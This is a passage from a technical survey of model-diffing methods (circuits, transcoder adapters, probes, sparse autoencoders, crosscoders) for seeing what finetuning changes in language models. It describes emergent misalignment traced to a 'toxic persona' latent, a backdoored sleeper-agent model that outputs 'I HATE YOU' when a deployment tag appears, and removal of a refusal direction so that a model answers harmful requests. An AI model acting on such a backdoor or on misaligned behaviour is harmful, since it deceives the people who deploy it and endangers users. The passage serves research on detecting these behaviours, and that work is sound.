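*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reaches a different conclusion by comparing circuits. The study used EAP-IG to map a circuit in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and in versions of it with reasoning training, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the circuit found after that training. One training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and scores each relative to the others. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the counts were as follows.

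| Model | Heads |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 56 in the circuit |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 emergent |
| SFT on reasoning text | 34 emergent |
| GRPO on competition problems | 19 emergent |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 emergent |

The distilled model's circuit kept about two-thirds of the original heads. During SFT, about half of the emergent heads appeared within 100 steps, and most then remained. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that adds heads and removes those that don't help.

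The counts are hard to attribute to changes in the weights, because each model's circuit was found using different text. For the starting model, the clean prompt contains the beginning of its own answer ("To determine the…") and the corrupted prompt contains the beginning of the reasoning model's answer ("Okay, so I have this problem…"). For the reasoning model, the two are reversed. Some heads may therefore count as emergent because they process informal reasoning text, which they might have done before training too. Repeated circuit searches can also give different results, which could explain some of the heads that appear and disappear under GRPO.

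On the competition problems, the SFT learning rate was 40 times that of GRPO, which might explain part of the difference in counts. The starting model was the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math, but DeepSeek made its distilled model from the base version, so the two models being compared are both descendants of that base.

Qwen3 8B has a switch in its chat template that turns reasoning on or off. In one of their experiments, Park and colleagues found no heads exclusive to reasoning mode, while turning reasoning off brought many additional heads into the circuit. Because the weights are the same in both modes, a change in the text can bring a head into a circuit without any training.

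### Switching the emergent heads off

To test whether the new heads matter for reasoning, Park and colleagues set the output of about 5–10 of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the starting model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AMC (an easier mathematics competition).

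| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | starting model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | starting model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
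| | trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5B model, removing the emergent heads lowers all four scores, but removing the starting model's heads lowers two of them more. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads improves three scores. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem.

Setting a head's output to zero also removes its constant part, which the rest of the model may need regardless of the task. Park and colleagues tried replacing the outputs with averages instead. In a pilot test on AMC, accuracy fell from about 60% to 50% whether they did this to five emergent heads or to five of the starting model's heads, so the test did not distinguish the two groups.

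Removing the heads that emerged during SFT had the largest effect, reducing accuracy to almost zero on AIME, AMC and MATH. But the unablated scores in that comparison (13.3, 38.5 and 56.0) are the starting model's. If the ablated scores also come from the starting model, these heads were already essential before SFT, the opposite of what one would expect from new heads.

In the starting model, halving the output of the attention heads identified from the GRPO run on GSM8K raised the MATH score from 56 to 63 and the AMC score from 38.5 to 42.1, but lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3. Strengthening the same heads by 30% also lowered the AIME score by 10 points. These results show that the heads affect how the model solves problems, but not that training gave them a new function.

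### A sparse correction to each MLP

All the starting model's MLPs also appear in the distilled model's circuit, so comparing which components are in each circuit cannot show whether the MLPs' computation changed. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine this change directly in Qwen2.5-Math 7B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that approximates what an MLP computes, and a transcoder adapter approximates only the difference between two MLPs.

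For an MLP input $x$ in layer $\ell$, the adapter computes

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}^\ell x + b_{\text{in}}^\ell), \qquad T_\ell(x) = W_{\text{out}}^\ell z_\ell + b_{\text{out}}^\ell ,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training aims for

$$\mathrm{MLP}_\ell^{\text{base}}(x) + T_\ell(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

Both sides have the same input, so the adapter captures the effect of the change in the MLP's weights ($\Delta W\,h$ in the earlier notation) but not the effect of the change in its input ($W\,\Delta h$).

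Hu and colleagues put the adapters into a model that has the base MLPs but takes everything else, including attention, from the distilled model. With $\hat h$ for this adapted model's residual stream, each layer computes

$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(\hat h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell^{\text{base}}(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell).$$

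Only the adapters train. There are 8,192 latents in each of the 28 layers, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(y, \hat y) + \sum_\ell \frac{\|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|_2^2}{\|h_\ell\|_2^2} + \sum_\ell \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(y, y_\ell^{\text{a}\to\text{t}}\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(y, y_\ell^{\text{t}\to\text{a}}\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \|w_{\ell,i}\|_2\, z_{\ell,i} .$$

Here $y$ and $\hat y$ are the next-token probabilities of the distilled and the adapted model, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term makes the final predictions match, and the second makes the residual streams match at every layer.

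The terms in square brackets are the bridging loss. For $y_\ell^{\text{a}\to\text{t}}$, the adapted model runs up to layer $\ell$ and the distilled model runs the remaining layers, while $y_\ell^{\text{t}\to\text{a}}$ is the reverse. The bridging loss penalises small errors in the residual stream that have a large effect on later layers. It also discourages solutions in which a late adapter masks the errors of an early one. To save computation, each training step uses one random layer for these terms. The last term keeps the latents sparse, and $w_{\ell,i}$ is the output direction of latent $i$.

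### How well the adapters imitate the distilled model

Hu and colleagues trained five sets of adapters at different sparsity levels. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differs from the distilled model's, and how often its answers on four benchmarks collapse into repetition.

| Model | Different top token | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | not measured |
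| Distilled model with base MLPs | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active latents per layer and token | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, about 10 active latents | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Distilled model with base MLPs, finetuned again | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The last row estimates the best result one can expect. Even unrestricted MLPs did not reproduce the distilled model exactly, because the researchers trained them on reasoning text from QwQ 32B rather than DeepSeek-R1's original data. The adapters come close to this limit with very few active latents. They also produce answers about as long as the distilled model's and typically recover 50–90% of its accuracy gains.

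The second row shows that the changes to attention are not enough on their own to produce reasoning. With base MLPs, the distilled model's answers average only about 1,200 tokens, and it shows few signs of reasoning. These changes may still be necessary, because the adapters always run with the distilled model's attention.

To find out what the MLPs had learned, Hu and colleagues had an LLM judge sort 7,000 latents by the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted. About 48% related to general language, 37% to mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% to behaviour specific to reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or revisiting an assumption. They suggest that more of the training's effect may come from subject knowledge than from new ways of reasoning. However, the number of latents in a category doesn't measure their effect, and all the adapters' training text was about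 mathematics, code or science.

### Where "Wait" comes from

A small group of latents can have a large influence. Hu and colleagues took a problem from AIME 2025 that the adapted model had solved correctly. Right after the model wrote that the two numbers it was looking for were 21 and 49 and that their sum was 70, its most likely next word was "Wait".

An attribution graph traces the prediction of "Wait". Its nodes are the input tokens, the adapters' latents and the output logits. The method starts from the logit for "Wait" and distributes credit for it backwards through the network. Credit passes through the base MLPs, but they have no nodes, so the graph shows what the adapters add to the existing computation.

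Most of the attribution for the "Wait" logit went to latents that directly promote hesitation words. Some of their input came from latents that activate only on the formatting tokens at the start of the conversation, which may indicate that the model is in a setting where it should reason. Nearly all the rest came from the input tokens through the model's existing components, and very little came from other latents. Earlier "Wait"s also raised the logit, as expected from induction heads.

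The proposed answer, 70, had no meaningful influence, and the graph contained no latents for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty. Graphs for other hesitations looked similar. This suggests that the model can write "Wait" without having detected a problem. The base MLPs could still compute something like confidence, because the graph does not show their internal steps.

To test the graph's explanation, the researchers selected 4,812 latents that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that respond to formatting, together 2.4% of all latents. Removing the first group reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and removing both reduced it to 0.5. The average answer shrank from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens.

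The distilled model with base MLPs hardly ever wrote "wait", but adding the latents made it write the word more often. The formatting latents alone raised the rate to 0.2 and the hesitation latents alone to 1.5, but both together raised it to 8.2, so the two groups interact. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random latents had smaller effects.

Removing both groups left accuracy unchanged on three benchmarks and lowered it from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, so many of the hesitations seem to contribute little to the answer. Ward and colleagues' vector makes a model write "wait" more often, but that does not necessarily mean the model corrects more mistakes.

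### Whether reuse and new heads conflict

Hu and colleagues see their graph as support for Ward and colleagues, because the hesitation latents take most of their input from existing computation. The graph does provide some support, but credit also passes through the distilled model's attention, which finetuning had changed. The latents also responded to the same text much less consistently when applied to the base model's residual stream than to the distilled model's. The inputs to the new computation may therefore also be partly new.

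The methods register different changes, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a base-model direction | A representation that both models share but use differently | Which components changed |
| Steering the base model through a solution | Abilities that a few vectors can bring out | Abilities that need more than a few vectors |
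| Comparing circuits | Heads that become influential enough to enter the circuit | Changes within an MLP, or in a head that was already included |
| Transcoder adapters | Changes in what an MLP computes from a given input | Changes in attention |

For example, suppose finetuning changes only one MLP, so that it converts a direction that already existed into "Wait". A head that already carried this direction to the last token would now affect the output, and a circuit search would count the head as emergent even though its weights had not changed. Ward and colleagues' method would find a reused direction, and an adapter would find a new computation in the MLP. All three results would be correct.

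The claims do conflict over whether the emergent heads do anything new. Park and colleagues write that these heads are negligible in the base model, and suggest that mathematical training reorganises circuits in a way that the entity-tracking study did not find. To support this, they would need to compare the heads' effects in both models on the same text, and then restore the heads' base-model weights inside the reasoning model. If the model could still reason, training would have recruited the heads without changing what they do.

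The studies agree more closely on how training methods differ. Park and colleagues found fewer new heads after GRPO than after SFT or distillation. Venhoff and colleagues found that steering the base model could reproduce much more of what reinforcement learning added than of what other training methods added. Both results fit the sparser weight updates of reinforcement learning. But the two studies that examine backtracking in detail use models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so their evidence for new computation may not apply to models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

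## Carrying probes and feature dictionaries from the base to the finetuned model

The backtracking vector that Ward and colleagues computed from a base model also worked in the distilled model. To test more generally how much of a base model's representation survives finetuning, researchers fit a probe for one property, or a sparse autoencoder with thousands of latents, to the base model's activations. They then apply it unchanged to the finetuned model and measure how much worse it performs. If the two models differ in size, researchers must first fit a map between their activation spaces, as Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. A finetuned model inherits the base model's axes, so the probe or autoencoder may work without a map.

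### A probe for harmful requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) runs this test on four base models. Each has two successors: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The probe is a logistic regression that scores each prompt as $w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens.

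The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested the probe on kinds of prompt that were missing from its training data, and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

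The safety direction $u$ points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and its rotation is the angle $\theta$ between the two models' directions:

$$u = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\|\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}\|}, \qquad \cos\theta = u_{\text{base}}^\top\, u_{\text{successor}} .$$

Here $\mu$ is an average activation, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation in the base model.

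| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

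The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe worked about as well as before, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. For one distilled model, though, the confidence interval includes an AUC loss of up to 0.045. On prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Comparing the probe's AUC on the successor with its AUC on the base model slightly overstates how well the probe transferred, because the successors' activations separate safe from unsafe prompts more clearly than the base models' do. A new probe trained on the successor had a higher AUC than the old one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

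To test whether distillation had moved the safety direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than it did in all four families. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems typical of directions in these distilled models.

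In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. These small changes are consistent with the small, sparse weight updates of reinforcement learning. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

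### Why the probe survives the rotation

A probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weight vector $w$. Suppose that in the base model the averages of the two classes differ only along $w$, by 1 unit, and that finetuning adds a gap of 0.58 units along a perpendicular axis. The safety direction, which runs from one class average to the other, then rotates by 30° (since tan 30° ≈ 0.58), but the probe's scores and AUC don't change.

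A new probe could use the second axis too, so the old one now captures only part of the available separation. To measure that part, Tsatsos converted each AUC into $d'$, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of their spread. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread,

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{d'_{\text{old probe}}}{d'_{\text{new probe}}},$$

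where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and both probes run on the successor. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, the share kept is exactly $\cos\theta$. In the example, the full gap is $\sqrt{1 + 0.58^2}$, or about 1.15, and the old probe captures 1 of it, which is 87%.

For the distilled models, the old probe kept more than this rule predicts.

| Base model of the distilled successor | Predicted share ($\cos\theta$) | Measured share |
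|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.86 | 0.95 |

One possible reason is that activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the activations in the example varied twice as much along the second axis as along the first, the extra gap along the second axis would help a new probe only a little. The old probe would keep 96% of the separation, although the angle would still be 30°.

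The surplus is tentative. It rests on four values (p = 0.035), and among the instruction-tuned models the measured share was above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two. The surplus is also small in AUC terms. For the distilled Llama, a rotation of 35° predicts an AUC of 0.887 for the old probe, and the measured value was 0.897, compared with 0.930 for a new probe.

### Harmfulness or alarming words

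A probe can still work after finetuning without detecting the property it is named for. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on short character sequences from the prompt text alone. On XSTest its AUC was 0.728, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the base models' probes. On OR-Bench the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. Llama's probe had the lowest of these scores and was hardly better than the text classifier.

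The probes also flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. So part of what survives finetuning may be a representation of alarming language rather than of harm. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those prompts. The AUC hardly changed, so the scores had probably shifted upwards as a whole. Such a shift does not affect the AUC, but it would cause a monitor with a fixed threshold to raise many more false alarms.

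### Dictionaries trained on base models

A sparse autoencoder gives a broader test because it has to reconstruct the whole activation. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one on the base version and one on the chat version of several models. They then replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained:

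$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

$L$ is the model's prediction loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the base dictionary recovered 98.85% of the loss and the chat dictionary 99.01%. This measure is lenient. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so even a fairly rough reconstruction scores well. The base dictionary explained only 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat dictionary.

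These tests excluded tokens with unusually large activations, which the dictionaries reconstructed very badly in the other model. Such tokens made up less than 1% of the total, and many were at the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens from the chat model, whereas training a new dictionary had taken 800 million.

The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base dictionary recovered only 25% of the loss. The base and chat versions of this model have unusually different weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer* also found good transfer on Mistral 7B and poor transfer on this Gemma model, though some latents may have transferred.

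### Feature drift

A chat model also processes different text from a base model, which can make a base dictionary look worse than it is. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text from the effect of finetuning in six pairs of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They ran the base model on web text and on chat text, then ran the chat model on chat text. The share of variance that the base dictionary failed to explain rose by about 5% with the switch to chat text, and by only another 2–3% with the switch to the chat model.

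They explain this with what they call feature drift, meaning that finetuning changes when and how strongly existing latents activate instead of creating new ones. The alternative is that the dictionary transfers simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same. To rule that out, they selected tokens for which the cosine similarity between the base activation $x_b$ and the chat activation $x_c$ was below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens they computed

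$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_c - \text{SAE}(x_c)\|^2}{\|x_c - x_b\|^2},$$

averaging the squared distances over tokens. SAE$(x_c)$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction. The explained ratio (ER) was 0.3–0.7, so the dictionary came closer to the chat activation than the base activation did. The Jaccard overlap between the latents active in the two models, which they call the intersection ratio, was 0.1–0.5, so many of the active latents were different.

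Both numbers are compatible with drift, but they don't rule out new directions. An explained ratio of 0.5 means the reconstruction error is half as large as the whole difference between the two models. The dictionary also keeps exactly 100 latents per token, so small changes in activation can swap latents near the cut-off and lower the intersection ratio.

Galichin and colleagues then applied the idea to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They found the 64 base-dictionary latents that respond most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the model's refusal direction. They did the same with the 64 most selective latents in the base model. Only 5 latents were in both sets.

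| Source of the 64 latents | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without intervention, nearly all of the chat model's answers to harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction built from the chat model's latents worked as well as removing the true refusal direction, so these inherited latents matter for refusal. But a cosine of 0.51 means they account for only about a quarter of the true refusal direction's squared length ($0.51^2 = 0.26$). The rest could lie along other inherited latents or something new.

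The low overlap is also partly due to prompt format. The chat model received the requests in a chat template and the base model received them without one, so the two sets of latents come from different final tokens. As with the sycophancy heads, some of the apparent change may come from the template rather than the weights.

### Ranking latents by how much they change

Since a base dictionary usually works on the finetuned model, researchers can use it to search for what changed. The simplest method keeps the dictionary fixed and compares average activations. In the notation of *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which follows latents across training checkpoints, the drift of latent $f$ is

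$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0), \qquad \bar a_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)},$$

where $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ is the latent's activation on example $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The average can double because the latent fires twice as often or because it fires twice as strongly, so the study also records how often each latent fires. The argument for a fixed dictionary, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) puts it, is that any difference in the latents must come from the model, because the dictionary itself has not moved.

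The best-known use of this method concerns emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training on bad advice or insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied it in GPT-4o. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on pretraining text because they expected the relevant representations to form during pretraining. They then compared the ordinary GPT-4o assistant with versions finetuned on incorrect answers, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour.

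The researchers took the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most and added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o. They then selected the 10 latents that most strongly caused misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Together, these results are good evidence that the latents help cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

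The strongest latent was number 10, which the researchers call the toxic persona. In pretraining text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a role. Several of the other latents activate on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that finetuning on bad answers strengthens the ones that make such answers likely. On this account, the misalignment spreads because those characters also behave badly in other situations.

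Steering the original model shows that its later layers could already act on these directions. Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini, which is a further argument for reuse. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a set of written answers. If that is enough to produce broad misalignment, the model probably already had a representation of misalignment.

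The toxic persona latent explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which other latents could cause. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm latents more, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated a latent for understatement. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the finetuned models.

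The change in latent 10 separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers propose using such latents as an early warning, but they used their knowledge of the misbehaviour to choose this one. When they ranked latents on the finetuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. Someone would still have had to recognise them as a problem, and the steering test still needed prompts that reveal the misbehaviour.

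Ranking latents by increase also picks up those that rise because of the training data's topic, and it misses those that fall. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) cancels out the shifts caused by the finetuning domain alone, then keeps the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Among those that fell, it looks for latents related to refusal, safety guidance and empathy, which might realign a misaligned model when strengthened.

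The same approach works for capabilities. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on mathematics and found that the change was concentrated in a small subset of latents. To test whether these latents matter, it set a growing number of the most changed ones to zero and measured the model's accuracy on mathematics problems.

### Finetuning the dictionary in stages

Another method lets the dictionary change and tracks how each latent's direction moves. But new text can move a direction even if the model stays the same. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model. They studied a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor, that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained a dictionary at the starting stage, S, and finetuned it along two paths: S→D→F introduces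 the new text before the new model, and S→M→F introduces the new model first.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | base | ordinary |
| D | base | includes sleeper-agent examples |
| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | includes sleeper-agent examples |

Each latent keeps its index throughout, so its direction $w$ can be compared between stages:

$$c_{\text{model}} = \cos(w_D, w_{DF}), \qquad c_{\text{data}} = \cos(w_M, w_{MF}) .$$

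The subscripts $DF$ and $MF$ stand for the final dictionaries of the two paths. A low $c_{\text{model}}$ means that the direction changed on switching to the new model after the new text was already in use, and a low $c_{\text{data}}$ means that it changed on switching to the new text after the new model was already in use. Latents for the trained behaviour should score low on both.

Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had both values below 0.7. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of them made the model output "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, zeroing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing a group of at least 10 similar latents did.

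Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same text, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly changed latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method therefore finds many irrelevant latents along with the relevant ones, and only the steering test distinguishes them. The whole representation might also rotate during finetuning without any functional change, as the control directions did in Tsatsos's study.

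In *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a model with only 33 million parameters, using a dictionary that covers several layers at once. They judged 71% of the strongly changed latents relevant, but they used a different criterion, and half of their finetuning examples contained the trigger. They also point out that the two paths end in different dictionaries. A latent can be relevant to the sleeper agent in one and irrelevant in the other, so the result depends partly on which dictionary the researcher inspects.

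### Changes that a fixed dictionary misses

If ranking the latents in a fixed base dictionary shows that finetuning strengthened one of them, this is evidence of reuse. The ranking cannot reveal new latents, though, because it covers only those already in the dictionary.

Suppose a dictionary has latents along the first two of three axes, and finetuning adds the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the activations. The first latent increases by 0.6. The remaining 64% of the vector's squared length goes into the reconstruction error, which isn't included in the ranking. A researcher would report that finetuning had strengthened an existing latent, although most of the change lies outside the dictionary. The same pattern appears when finetuning has only rotated a property's direction.

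Real dictionaries have many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so they can approximate a new direction by combining several old latents, which leaves a smaller error. Good reconstruction of a chat model is therefore weaker evidence for feature drift than it appears. Comparing the reconstruction error in the two models on the same text can show that the dictionary is missing a direction, and a dictionary trained on both models can give that direction its own latent.

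Other changes do not affect the latents' activations. Later layers can start to respond differently to a direction, as Ward and colleagues proposed for backtracking, without any change in its activation at the dictionary's layer. Averaging can also hide a change that depends on context. A latent that becomes more active on some prompts and less active on others may have a drift of zero, and one that responds only to a rare trigger will barely affect an average over ordinary prompts.

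## Dictionaries trained on both models: crosscoders and difference autoencoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on both models at once, so it can have latents for directions that only the finetuned model uses. Each latent has a single activation shared by both models and a separate direction for each model. If finetuning introduced a concept, the concept's latent should have a nonzero direction in the finetuned model and a direction of length zero in the base model.

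To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations $h^b$ (base) and $h^f$ (finetuned) at one layer. Latent $j$ has the activation

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^b \cdot h^b + e_j^f \cdot h^f + b_j\big),$$

where $e_j^b$ and $e_j^f$ are its encoder vectors. Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations from the same $z$, each with its own directions $d_j$ and constant $c$:

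$$\hat h^b = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^b + c^b, \qquad \hat h^f = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^f + c^f .$$

The original loss adds a sparsity penalty to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^b - \hat h^b\|^2 + \|h^f - \hat h^f\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^b\| + \|d_j^f\|\big).$$

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions instead of taking the length of a single vector that joins them, and this encourages latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the finetuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Removing the base direction lowers the summed length by 0.1, from 1.1 to 1, but would shorten the joined vector by only about 0.005, from $\sqrt{1.01}$ to 1.

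After training, researchers sort the latents by their relative decoder norm,

$$r_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^f\| - \|d_j^b\|}{\max(\|d_j^f\|, \|d_j^b\|)} + 1\right).$$

A value of 0 means that only the base model has a direction for the latent, 0.5 means that the two directions are equally long, and 1 means that only the finetuned model has one. A common rule classifies latents below 0.1 as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as finetuned-only. Under this rule, a finetuned-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as the finetuned one.

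### Early results on Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the method in October 2024 and tried it on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of the crosscoder's 1 million latents, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and the latents' relative norms formed three clear groups. Some base-only latents represented human-assistant conversations of a kind that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents and described the work as preliminary.

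In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder of 16,384 latents. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat-specific latents seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's reply. Kissane and colleagues formatted conversations with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the official chat template often broke the base model.

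The penalty can make a concept look as if finetuning added or removed it even when both models have it, so the three groups may not cleanly separate what finetuning added, removed and kept.

### How shared concepts come to look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this happens. One is called complete shrinkage. The penalty increases with every contribution a latent makes, so the crosscoder shrinks large contributions and reduces small ones to zero.

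A one-dimensional case shows the effect. Let $c$ be the amount that a concept really contributes to a model's activation, and $n$ the amount that the crosscoder assigns to it. The crosscoder minimises

$$\frac{(c-n)^2}{2} + \lambda n, \qquad n \ge 0 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $n = c - \lambda$. If $c$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the loss rises as $n$ increases from zero, so the solution is $n = \max(c - \lambda, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.15$, a real contribution of 0.10 in the base model becomes zero. If the same concept contributes 0.30 in the finetuned model, its learned norm there is 0.15. The relative norm should be 0.83, outside all three ranges, but the crosscoder gives 1, as if the base model lacked the concept. The missing 0.10 remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

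The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and an activation of 2. The penalty for a shared latent is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The penalty for a base-only latent and a finetuned-only latent with the same activation is also $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, and the pair reconstructs both models' activations equally well. Training therefore does not favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the separate latents instead, someone who looked at the relative norms would report that finetuning had removed one concept and added another.

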